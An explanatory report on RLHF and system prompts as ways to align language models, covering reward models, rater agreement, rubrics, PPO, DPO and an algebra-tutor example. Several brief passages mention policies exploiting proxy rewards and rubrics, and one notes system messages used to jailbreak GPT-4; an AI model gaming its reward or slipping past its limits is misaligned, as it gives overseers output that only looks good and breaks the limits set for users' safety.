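# Human feedback training and system prompts as ways to align language models

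## Two ways to steer a language model

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. The companies that build these models want them to answer questions, keep to a task, refuse some requests and hold a certain tone, and they have two main tools for this. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts the network itself so that it produces the kind of answers that people rated highly. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions placed before each conversation, usually hidden from the user. Commercial chatbots generally use both.

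Three parties shape a conversation with a language model. The developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trains the model. The operator is the business that deploys the model in a product and writes the system prompt. The user talks to the model. One company can be both developer and operator, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. The same three roles appear in OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets boundaries and trains models to respect them, "developers" direct applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work. What OpenAI calls a "developer" is what this report calls an operator.

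Suppose an operator sells an algebra tutor. A student with homework due types in 3x + 2y = 7 and 9x − 4y = 1 and asks for the values of x and y, but the operator wants the student to learn how to find them. *AI is changing how students learn — or avoid learning* (Medzerian, 2025) describes similar behaviour in a University of Southern California study, where most students used tools like ChatGPT to shortcut assignments unless their professors guided them towards something better.

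### What training does to the weights

Developers make a model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the network works through a huge body of text and learns to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, build up the probability of a whole text one token at a time. For a text of *n* tokens, $w_1$ to $w_n$, it is the probability of the first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on to the end:

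$$P_\theta(w_1, \dots, w_n) = P_\theta(w_1) \times P_\theta(w_2 \mid w_1) \times \cdots \times P_\theta(w_n \mid w_1, \dots, w_{n-1})$$

Here θ stands for the weights, the billions of adjustable numbers inside the network, and the vertical bar means "given". Pretraining adjusts θ to make the training texts as probable as possible. That objective has no special term for questions, answers or users.

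Pretrained models can produce odd results. The RLHF Book, an online textbook, shows how Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 405B continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The continuation starts with George W. Bush, moves on to the governor of Florida, and then breaks into fragments that resemble an online almanac. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training Llama further, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms, and stops. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an even clearer example. OpenAI's GPT-3 received a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, and returned three more requests for stories. This is a sensible prediction, since a page with one writing exercise often has others, but it is useless as an answer.

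Post-training, the second stage, is all the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The RLHF Book divides it into supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates good example answers; preference fine-tuning, which includes RLHF; and reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. In early 2023 most of the field's interest was in RLHF. It is now one of several components of post-training, used particularly to improve qualities that people can recognise more easily than they can specify.

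In RLHF, people compare answers to the same prompt and say which is better. The developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgements with a single number, and then adjusts the language model's weights so that its answers score well. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. It means a probability distribution over answers *y* given a prompt *x*, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. The score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for a quality the developer cannot measure directly. The RLHF Book calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective", and much of the trouble with RLHF comes from the difference between the score and that quality.

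### What a prompt does to the context

Once a product is running, the model's weights normally stay fixed from one message to the next, while the contents of the context window change. The context window is the text the model uses to generate each new token. It holds the system prompt, the conversation so far, and any documents or search results that the product adds. Its size is limited. GPT-4 launched in 2023 with a window of 8,192 tokens, and OpenAI gave some customers a version with 32,768, or about 50 pages. Current models have much larger windows.

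If *c* is the system prompt and *u* is the rest of the conversation, the model draws its answer *y* from $\pi_\theta(y \mid c, u)$. RLHF changes the weights θ and a system prompt changes *c*, and most of the practical differences follow from this. Changing θ requires a training run and affects every product that uses the new weights. The run can be small compared with pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues used 60 petaflop/s-days of computing to train their largest model with human feedback, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. Changing *c* takes as long as editing a paragraph. It affects only the conversations that include the new text and leaves the weights unchanged.

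However, system prompts depend on post-training to work reliably. A system prompt is only more text, and a purely pretrained model may continue an instruction instead of following it, as in the frog example. Post-training makes models follow instructions in the context dependably enough to build a product on. Ouyang and colleagues provide a rough measure of how much it adds. Their raters preferred the trained model's answers to those of plain GPT-3 85% of the time, and to those of GPT-3 prompted with worked examples 71% of the time. So prompting closed part of the gap, but training accounted for the larger part, at least with a 2020 model and raters from the same project.

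When prompted to be respectful, the models trained on human feedback produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that prompt the advantage disappeared, and when prompted to be toxic, they were much more toxic than GPT-3. Training had made the models more responsive to their context, whether it called for respectful or toxic output.

### The two tools in the algebra tutor

When OpenAI introduced GPT-4, it published a sample system message for this kind of tutor, which AIwire (2023) quoted: "You are a tutor that always responds in the Socratic style." The message also told the model not to give the student the answer. Given the two equations, GPT-4 asked whether the student could see a way to combine them to eliminate a variable. When the student demanded the answer, it still withheld it and returned to the Socratic method. The operator got this behavior by writing a few sentences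 of English, without training the model.

Human feedback training shapes a model through raters' choices between answers. A rater might compare two answers to the algebra question, one that solves the equations and one that asks a leading question. Without more context, the rater may well choose the solution, because the question asked for it. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their raters could not see the setting in which an answer would appear. Such a rater cannot tell whether the user is a pupil or an engineer checking a calculation. The developer could write guidelines telling raters to favour the leading question, but a model that learned this as a general habit would quiz the engineer too. A better plan is to train on conversations that contain system prompts, so that the model learns to tutor when the context calls for it and whose instruction prevails when operator and user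 disagree.

OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) announced a ChatGPT setting that offers guiding questions and hints instead of quick answers. The setting ran on custom system instructions, which OpenAI had written with teachers and other experts. OpenAI chose a prompt because it could revise one quickly in response to students, and accepted that this would bring "some inconsistent behavior and mistakes across conversations". It planned to train the behaviour into its main models once it knew what worked. Willison (2025) tried several ways of getting ChatGPT to reveal the instructions and received the same text each time, which suggests that it was the real prompt. Users could switch study mode off in the middle of a conversation, so a student who only wanted the answer could still get it.

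A critic's 2026 blog post, *Another death in the AI-in-education family*, reported that study mode had gone from ChatGPT's ordinary menu, though typing a slash in the web version still brought it up. The post also reported that ChatGPT would supposedly detect studying and hold back answers automatically. In August, OpenAI introduced a separate product for users under 18. According to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), it can guide a teenager who asks for a quick answer towards the steps, and it can redirect an apparent attempt to shortcut homework to study mode. Parents can also set hours when study mode is on by default. This setting, which is separate from both training and prompt wording, lets someone other than the student decide when study mode is on, and that may matter more to a tired fifteen-year-old than how well the instructions were written.

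### What "aligned" might mean

Is the tutor that withholds the answer aligned? It depends on what the word means, and people use it in several ways.

Alignment can mean that the model follows instructions. Ouyang and colleagues start from this definition, though they include implicit intentions, such as wanting a truthful answer, as well as explicit ones. If alignment means following instructions, the tutor is aligned with the operator but not with the student, who also gave a clear instruction.

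Alignment can also mean satisfying preferences, which raises the question of whose. Ouyang and colleagues are unusually frank about this. Their method fitted the model to the judgements of about 40 contractors, who agreed with one another about 73% of the time and followed instructions that the researchers had written. The prompts came from OpenAI's customers, whose aims can differ from those of the people using their products. For instance, a customer might want a model that maximises time spent on its platform.

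The word can also mean that the model serves people's interests, which may differ from what they approve of at the moment. The student would probably give the bare solution a thumbs-up and might regret it in the exam. But withholding the solution doesn't necessarily help the student, and even a product called a tutor can fail to serve students' interests. Liu, Sweet and colleagues, in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, ran a randomised trial with 2,379 undergraduates at a large US public university. Among sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and participation in the online course system by 0.90. Across all courses, it lowered grades by 0.29 standard deviations, though the statistical evidence was weaker. Other reports are more positive. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*,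 reported a hint that a little AI-powered maths practice might help struggling middle schoolers. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) described promising gains with tools like study mode, but also raised the question of how to assess a learner's progress over time and not just on a final exam.

OpenAI does not want its models to settle such matters alone. In March 2026 it described benefiting humanity as its own goal, not one for models to pursue autonomously. It wanted models to follow a chain of command made up of the Model Spec and the applicable instructions, because training them to obey only what OpenAI thought good for society would mean ruling on morality at a very broad level. The October 2026 revision calls for more judgement. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models also need to understand human intentions and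 values, so that they can act well when their instructions don't cover a situation. How much that understanding should influence a model tutoring a student who insists on the answer is still open to argument.

### From video clips to system messages

RLHF began with simulated robots and Atari games rather than language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train systems to do tasks whose goals nobody can write down as a formula, such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. A simple hand-written reward for such a task tends to produce behaviour that earns the reward without achieving the goal. They instead showed people pairs of video clips of the system's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. The system learned many of the tasks with feedback on less than 1% of its interactions, and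 about an hour of a person's time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

Three years later Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. They regarded the usual automatic score, ROUGE, which compares a summary with one that a person wrote, as a rough proxy for quality. They trained a model with 1.3 billion weights using about 65,000 human comparisons. People preferred its summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had learned only by imitation. Some of the advantage arose because the models trained with feedback wrote longer summaries.

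In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues extended the task from writing summaries to following all kinds of instructions. Raters preferred the output of one of their InstructGPT models, with 1.3 billion weights, to that of GPT-3, with 175 billion. ChatGPT, released at the end of that year, made the technique famous. When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, it presented the system message as a way for its business customers to set the model's style and task. OpenAI conceded in the same announcement that system messages were the easiest way to "jailbreak" the model, or get it past its limits.

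Both methods therefore had known weaknesses from the start: human feedback training optimizes a proxy for what people want, and models don't always follow system prompts. For the algebra tutor, that leaves some practical questions. How are thousands of hurried comparisons turned into a single score, and what happens to the answers when training optimizes heavily for that score? Do raters reward a model for telling students that their working is right when it is wrong? What can the operator's few sentences change, how often will the model follow them when a student pushes back, and could anyone guarantee that it will? If everything works as designed, will the student be better off a year later, and will the classmates, teachers and future employers who never used the tutor be better off too?

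## How preference ratings become a reward signal

Suppose a rater sees two answers to the student who wants the values of x and y. Answer A works through the equations and gives x = 1 and y = 2. Answer B asks the student how the y terms might cancel. The rater picks one, and the developer stores the prompt, both answers and the choice. After training on tens of thousands of these records, the reward model can score answers no rater has seen.

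### Who rates, and what they see

Most of the ratings behind popular models come from professional workforces, usually hired through data companies. The RLHF Book describes a fairly small contract that costs about $500,000 and runs for six weeks, with a new batch of ratings each week. The early batches mainly help calibrate the raters, and the buyer expects to discard more of them than of the later ones. By the fourth or fifth week, the ratings should be visibly improving the model, though they may not for a first-time team. Ratings also work best on answers from the model in training or a close relative, because models write differently, so ratings bought for last year's model are less useful for this year's.

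Users supply ratings too. ChatGPT has sometimes shown people two answers and asked which they prefer, and many chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Some companies train on these ratings, and others use them only to compare models.

Paid raters usually see the conversation so far and at least two possible replies. One common scale has five points, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with a tie in the middle. Anthropic's early work used eight points, which rules out ties. But developers commonly reduce the rating to a record of which reply won before they train the reward model. The record is then the same whether a rater preferred A because it was slightly clearer or because B was dangerously wrong.

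### What the guidelines ask

The best-known public guidelines are OpenAI's for InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to judge whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless. A helpful answer follows the user's intention, uses clear language, doesn't ramble, and answers the question the user meant to ask, even if they worded it badly. Raters first gave each answer a score from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. Then they ranked all the answers to the prompt. The interface encouraged ties between answers of similar quality, but the researchers dropped the ties when they trained the reward model.

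When helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness conflicted, raters producing the training data put helpfulness first, and the reward model learned that priority. In OpenAI's final evaluations, raters instead put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which Ouyang and colleagues describe as what they really cared about. The researchers did not use this order in training because it would have meant deciding when the model should refuse, a problem they postponed.

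For borderline cases, the evaluation guidelines told raters to choose the answer they would rather get from a customer assistant who was trying to help them with the task. Most people would probably choose "x = 1 and y = 2". The guidelines have no criterion for whether the user learns anything.

### How far raters agree

OpenAI chose its roughly 40 contractors with a screening test that measured, among other things, how well a candidate's rankings matched those of the researchers, with a soft cut-off of 75% agreement. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey about themselves, about three-quarters were under 35, and the largest national groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%. Once hired, the contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A separate group that took no screening test agreed slightly more often, at 77.3%, which suggests that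 the screening had not inflated the contractors' agreement rate.

How often raters agree depends heavily on the pair of responses they are comparing. In the earlier work on summaries, Stiennon and colleagues found agreement rates from about 65%, for their least proficient raters and hardest comparisons, to about 85% for easy comparisons, where chance would give 50%. Taking the majority view of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The researchers agreed with each other about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed, which suggests that much of the disagreement came from haste or from details that one person had missed. But people also tend to converge when they discuss a case, so the 95% doesn't prove that each pair had a right answer. Some disagreement reflects lasting differences between groups of people, which a later section covers.

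### From choices to scores

Most reward models rest on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. It gives each answer a hidden score, r. For a prompt *x*, the probability that a rater chooses A over B is

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}}$$

Dividing the top and bottom by $e^{r(x,A)}$ leaves an expression that contains only the difference between the scores:

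$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big)$$

The symbol σ stands for the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A gap of 1 gives 0.73, a gap of 2 gives 0.88, and a gap of 4.6 gives 0.99.

Now suppose that 100 raters compare the two tutoring answers and 73 of them choose A, the full solution. The gap that fits is the logarithm of the odds:

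$$r(x,A) - r(x,B) = \ln\frac{0.73}{0.27} \approx 1.0$$

The developer doesn't solve for the gap directly. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the model gave a low probability to what the rater actually chose. With $y_w$ for the winning answer and $y_l$ for the losing one, the loss for one comparison is

$$\text{loss} = -\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

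At a gap of 1.0, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, for a comparison in which the rater chose A, and −ln 0.27, or 1.31, for one in which the rater chose B. The average loss over all 100 raters is 0.58.

Training stops widening the gap between A's and B's scores at about 1, because 27 of the 100 choices went to B. A gap of 2 would cut the loss on each choice of A to 0.13 but raise it on each choice of B to 2.13, and the average loss would rise to 0.67. The slope of the loss shows the same balance. At a gap of about 1, each choice of A pushes the gap up with a strength of 0.27, the probability that the model gave to the other outcome, and each choice of B pushes it down with a strength of 0.73. These pushes cancel because 73 × 0.27 equals 27 × 0.73.

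The reward model pools evidence from different prompts, so a developer doesn't need a hundred ratings of every pair of responses. If raters choose worked solutions over leading questions for most homework problems, the reward model also gives worked solutions higher scores on problems that nobody has rated.

The network that does this is usually a modified language model. Liu and colleagues describe the usual construction, in which the developer replaces the final layer, which produces probabilities for the next token, with one that produces a single score. The earlier layers turn the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, with 4,096 in a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights and 12,288 in the largest GPT-3. The score is a weighted sum of that list. If the lists stayed fixed, finding the weights for this sum would be an ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two answers'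 lists. In practice, training also adjusts the rest of the network.

### InstructGPT's reward model

InstructGPT is an old model, but few companies have since described their training data as fully as Ouyang and colleagues did. They used about 13,000 prompts with example answers for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 prompts with rankings for the reward model, and 31,000 prompts with no human labels for reinforcement learning. Over 96% of the data was in English.

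For each prompt in the ranking set, a rater ranked between four and nine answers. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, so raters could produce many comparisons with little extra work. But each answer appeared in several pairs, so when the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted, memorising its training examples and getting worse on new ones. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together. They used a single reward model with 6 billion weights to train policies of every size, including the one with 175 billion, because larger reward models were less stable in training.

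Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and the rate was about the same among people who had rated none of the training data. This suggests that the model had not just learned the quirks of the 40 contractors who rated that data. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only what is in the source text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

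### What the score means

A reward score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt. Adding ten points to every answer's score for a prompt would leave the differences unchanged, so the predicted choices and the loss would also stay the same. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to set the zero point themselves, by shifting the scores so that the answers written by their contractors averaged 0. For the same reason, the formula gives no basis for comparing the score of an algebra answer with that of a poem.

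The score predicts raters' approval. If both answers to the algebra question are wrong, a rater can still choose one, and the reward model learns which wrong answer people prefer. The RLHF Book notes that the chosen answer is often only the best of those offered. It also lists rater habits that affect the data, such as giving too much weight to how an answer begins, or favouring length and certain kinds of formatting. Raters may also favour answers that agree with them, which a later section discusses. The loss does not distinguish choices based on these habits from choices based on good judgement.

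The score also doesn't measure how strongly raters feel. Imagine that 99 of 100 raters choose a tidy solution over the same solution with a stray comma, and that 99 of 100 choose a correct solution over one that would make the student fail the exam. Both pairs get a gap of 4.6. The Bradley-Terry formula treats predictable choices as strong preferences, which is reasonable when people waver between things they value about equally but wrong when everyone has the same slight preference. The gap doesn't show how strongly the minority felt, either. The 27 raters who chose the leading question may have been experienced teachers who felt strongly about it, or they may have clicked carelessly, and the fitted gap is 1.0 in both cases.

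Liu and colleagues trace part of this to an assumption that all raters share one way of choosing. Some researchers relax it by giving each rater a reliability figure that multiplies the score gap, so that a careless person's choices have less influence on the scores. A single figure per person is still crude, because someone can be reliable on cooking but not on algebra. Paying for more ratings of near-unanimous pairs is a poor use of money, because the information from one more rating is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that A wins. That product is 0.25 for an even split, 0.20 for 73–27, and only 0.01 for 99–1.

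A reward model gives each reply a single score, which assumes that preferences fit on one scale. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* traces this idea to a theorem that von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in 1947. The theorem shows that a single number for each option can represent a person's preferences if they are complete and consistent in certain ways. For example, anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. The lecture argues that almost none of these conditions hold for raters, whose preferences drift while they work and depend on how the question is put. The scores may still be good enough for choosing between two replies about algebra, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they represent the raters' preferences.

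### How often reward models are wrong

The simplest test of a reward model is whether it gives the higher score to the answer a person chose. InstructGPT's reward models did so 72.4% of the time for raters in the groups that supplied the training data, and 69.6% of the time for raters in a group that did not.

Those figures look better when compared with the 72.6% rate at which the raters agreed with each other. No model can predict every choice when the people choosing disagree. If raters are interchangeable, their agreement rate sets a range for the best possible score. If every pair was equally contested, 72.6% agreement implies a split of about 84 to 16 on each, and a perfect model would be right about 84% of the time. If some pairs were unanimous and the rest were evenly split, a perfect model would be right only about 73% of the time. The true ceiling lies between the two, so InstructGPT's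 reward models may have been close to it or more than ten points short.

Reward models can be tested on benchmarks with objectively right answers. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 100 of them on 1,865 prompts. Each prompt came with four answers, and in most categories only one was good, so guessing would score 25%. The best model, from the Skywork series, averaged 84.1%. It scored 96.7% on safety and 77.6% on mathematics, but only 66.3% on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u", which a few lines of code can check perfectly.

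One category, called Ties, has questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a colour of the rainbow." A good reward model should score all seven colours above any wrong answer and close to one another. If it scores "red" well above "green", a language model trained with it will learn to say "red".

Reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench, which had become too easy. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports that leading models were scoring above 95% on the original, and that it had flaws, including some "correct" answers that GPT-4 had picked. The paper also reports that the previous best result on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can judge content without being swayed by style, was 70.1% overall and 56.1% on the hard cases. A high benchmark score doesn't guarantee a good result in training. Malik and colleagues found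 that performance can drop significantly when the reward model and the policy come from different model families, so a developer can't simply choose the highest-scoring reward model.

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, tested whether a reward model agrees with the ratings it was trained on. Using Anthropic's public set of 160,800 comparisons, they examined a small open-source reward model, with 435 million weights, before and after its developers trained it on that set. Agreement with the raters rose from 57% to 74%. In the other 26% of pairs, the trained model gave the higher score to the answer the rater had rejected, which Revel and colleagues call alignment resistance. Their abstract links the 26% to parts of the data where an AI labeller disagreed with the raters, but they calculated it over the whole dataset. In 8% of pairs, the model agreed with the rater before training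 but not afterwards.

"Resistance" may be too strong a word for some of this. The researchers also had GPT-4 Turbo label every answer as helpful or not and harmless or not, and in 73% of pairs the labels gave no reason to prefer either answer. In the rest, they matched the rater's choice in 86% of the pairs that the reward model had right both before and after training, but in only 34% of those it had wrong both times. So GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model, which were trained separately, often agreed with each other and disagreed with the rater. Many of those human labels were probably noise, which a good reward model shouldn't reproduce. But Revel and colleagues also consider the possibility that both models picked up similar ideas of helpfulness from their pretraining and were both wrong.

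The study also found that changing an answer's tone could alter its ranking even when its substance stayed the same, which noisy ratings can't explain so easily. The researchers had another model reword 1% of the pairs while keeping the meaning, and the reward model's agreement with the raters fell from 74% to 71%. When the rewording made the preferred answer sound less positive, the odds that the reward model would now get the pair wrong rose by 13%. This is a modest effect in a small model.

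### AI judges and written rubrics

Ratings are slow, expensive and noisy, and as of 2026 developers have several substitutes for them. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the result. If a model solves a pair of equations and answers x = 1 and y = 2, the program can substitute those values and give a reward of 1 if both equations hold and 0 if they don't. But this check doesn't measure whether a model acting as a tutor should have given the student the answer.

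Developers can also use another language model as the judge. In Constitutional AI, an early version from Anthropic, a model uses a written list of principles to criticise answers and produce preference pairs, which train a reward model. In the tests by Malik and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 79.5%, with 89.8% on mathematics, well above the Skywork model, even though it had no special training as a reward model. But Manning, the RLHF Book's publisher, says in its summary of the chapter on synthetic data that judges are inconsistent and tend to favour their own kind of output.

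A rubric makes the judge's task narrower. Someone, or some model, writes a list of criteria for a particular prompt and gives each one a weight, positive for things the answer should do and negative for things it shouldn't. A judge then decides whether each criterion holds. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the formula that turns those verdicts into a reward between 0 and 1. If $w_k$ is the weight of criterion *k*, and $g_k$ is 1 when the judge finds that it holds and 0 otherwise, then

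$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

A rubric for the algebra tutor might give +5 for asking the student to take the next step, +3 for correct algebra, and −4 for stating the values of x and y. Ignoring signs, the weights add up to 12. Answer B, the leading question, earns all 12 points, including 4 for not stating the values, so its reward is 1. Answer A earns only the 3 points for correct algebra, for a reward of 0.25. Of the 100 imaginary raters, however, 73 had preferred A.

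A rubric can express an aim that raters would miss, and people can read it and argue about it, which is hard to do with the weights of a reward model. It still depends on the judgement of whoever chose scores such as −4. The resulting reward is also still a proxy, which a policy can learn to exploit as it can any other reward.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained models on medical and scientific questions with rubrics as the reward. On HealthBench, a set of health conversations, their best version achieved a relative gain of up to 31% over training with an AI judge that simply graded each answer on a scale. The relative gain on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, was up to 7%. The result supports writing the criteria down, but it doesn't show that rubrics beat human comparisons, because the baseline was another AI judge.

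Rubrics also help where a program can check the final answer, because the program gives a correct answer full marks even if the steps were nonsense. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work that deducts marks for spurious steps in mathematical reasoning. It also cites a study in which combining program-checked and rubric rewards worked better than using either alone.

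*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) is optimistic about training on imperfect rewards, but notes that rubric-based rewards depend strongly on the quality of the judge applying the rubric. One response is to use several judges. Earlier work had found that a panel of smaller models could evaluate answers better than one large model. *Judging the Judges* (2026) uses such a panel in training and includes the spread of its verdicts in the reward signal, whereas the Bradley-Terry fit averages out disagreement between raters.

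### What human ratings still supply

According to the RLHF Book, the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is not public, and by 2026 no open model had been released with both its human preference data and a full account of how the developer collected it. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) cites recent technical reports, including ones from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, as signs that rubrics, AI judges and programmatic checks now matter in large-scale training. This is consistent with Manning's summary, in which people handle the hard or sensitive cases and AI supplies most of the feedback.

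Companies still pay for human ratings. The RLHF Book says preference data is so rich a source that this style of training is hard to replace. It adds that the other main uses of human work are now writing prompts for post-training and handling tasks at the frontier of what models can do. A model that can't solve a problem is not much use for grading a solution it has no way to check.

Researchers also use human choices as the standard for judging automatic methods. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) tested its reward models partly on 16,000 pairs of answers that visitors had judged on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing two models' answers. It trained those reward models on preference data that people and AI had curated together.

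Even a system that writes its own rubrics may need people in this role. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a model to write a new rubric for each research question. The model receives a reward when its rubric ranks a report that people preferred above one they rejected. It loses a point for bad formatting, and an AI judge adds a score for the rubric's general quality. Only the first of these signals comes directly from human comparisons. Without it, the model could format its rubrics correctly and get a high score from the AI judge while using criteria that don't matter to the reports' readers.

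## What happens when a model is trained against the reward signal

Developers usually train the policy to score highly on the reward model, but penalise it for moving away from the model it started as. The reward model learned from ratings of that earlier model's answers, so its scores become less reliable as the policy starts to write differently. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) adds that the penalty keeps the answers varied, whereas training on reward alone could reduce them to a single high-scoring reply.

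### The objective and its exact solution

The starting point is the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. The developer looks for the policy π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. The second contains the KL divergence, which for a single prompt is

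$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the trained model and the reference model give every answer the same probability, and it grows as they move apart. It is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. β is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat, so a smaller β means stronger optimisation.

The objective has an exact solution. For one prompt, leaving out the *x*, it is

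$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

This is because the objective can be rewritten in terms of π* as $\beta \ln Z - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\|\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* maximizes the objective.

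The formula multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and Z rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose the student asks how to get rid of *y* in the two algebra equations, and the reference model has only three possible answers: a vague sentence with probability 0.6, a short explanation with probability 0.3, and a long, neatly formatted explanation with probability 0.1. The reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1, the factors are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, and the new probabilities are 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. The mean reward rises from 0.50 to 1.06.

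A real model has far too many possible answers for this calculation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ sequences of 100 tokens, and Z is a sum over all of them. Developers therefore use methods that approach the solution without computing Z.

### Proximal policy optimisation

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, works by trial and error. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts and the reward model scores them. The training program then subtracts the penalty from each score, which gives an adjusted reward:

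$$r(x,y) - \beta\big[\ln \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

An answer's reward is reduced if the policy has become more likely to give it than the reference model was. Another network estimates the reward the policy usually gets in that situation, and PPO compares the adjusted reward with this estimate. It makes the tokens in an answer more likely if the reward was above the estimate and less likely if it was below. The updated policy then writes new answers, and the cycle repeats.

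Each update uses answers from a slightly older version of the policy, so the data don't support a large update. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how PPO addresses this with a clipped objective. Once an update has changed a token's probability by a set proportion, often 20%, changing it further in the same direction doesn't improve the objective. Clipping slows the policy's changes, while the KL penalty keeps it from ending up too far from the reference model.

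For the three algebra answers, the process should settle where their adjusted rewards are equal. At the solution for β = 1, the adjusted reward is 2 − ln(0.343/0.1) for the long answer, 1 − ln(0.379/0.3) for the short one, and 0 − ln(0.279/0.6) for the vague one. All three come to 0.77, so moving probability from one answer to another no longer gains anything.

### Direct preference optimisation

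PPO needs a reward model, a policy that keeps generating text, and careful tuning. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to aim at the same solution with neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. They rearranged the formula for π* to give the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. The term with Z is the same for both answers, so it cancels. Let $s(y)$ be the logarithm of the policy's probability for an answer minus the logarithm of the reference model's. Putting $\beta s(y)$ in place of the reward in the reward model's loss gives the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO):

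$$-\ln \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w) - s(y_l)\,]\big)$$

Training on this loss makes the chosen answer $y_w$ more likely and the rejected answer $y_l$ less likely, relative to the reference model. Pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order have the most influence. A simpler version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

β has the same role as before. If raters' choices imply a reward gap of 1 between two answers, then at β = 1 the policy must multiply the odds of the better one by 2.7 to match. At β = 0.1 it must multiply them by about 22,000.

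In tests with models of up to 6 billion weights, DPO matched or beat PPO at summarising and single-turn dialogue, and it is much simpler to run. But it learns from a fixed set of comparisons, and the basic version never generates and scores new answers during training, so nothing checks what the policy has started to write.

### Best-of-N sampling

A developer can also use the reward model without changing the policy's weights. In best-of-N sampling, the model generates N answers to the user's prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Generating each reply this way takes N times as much computation.

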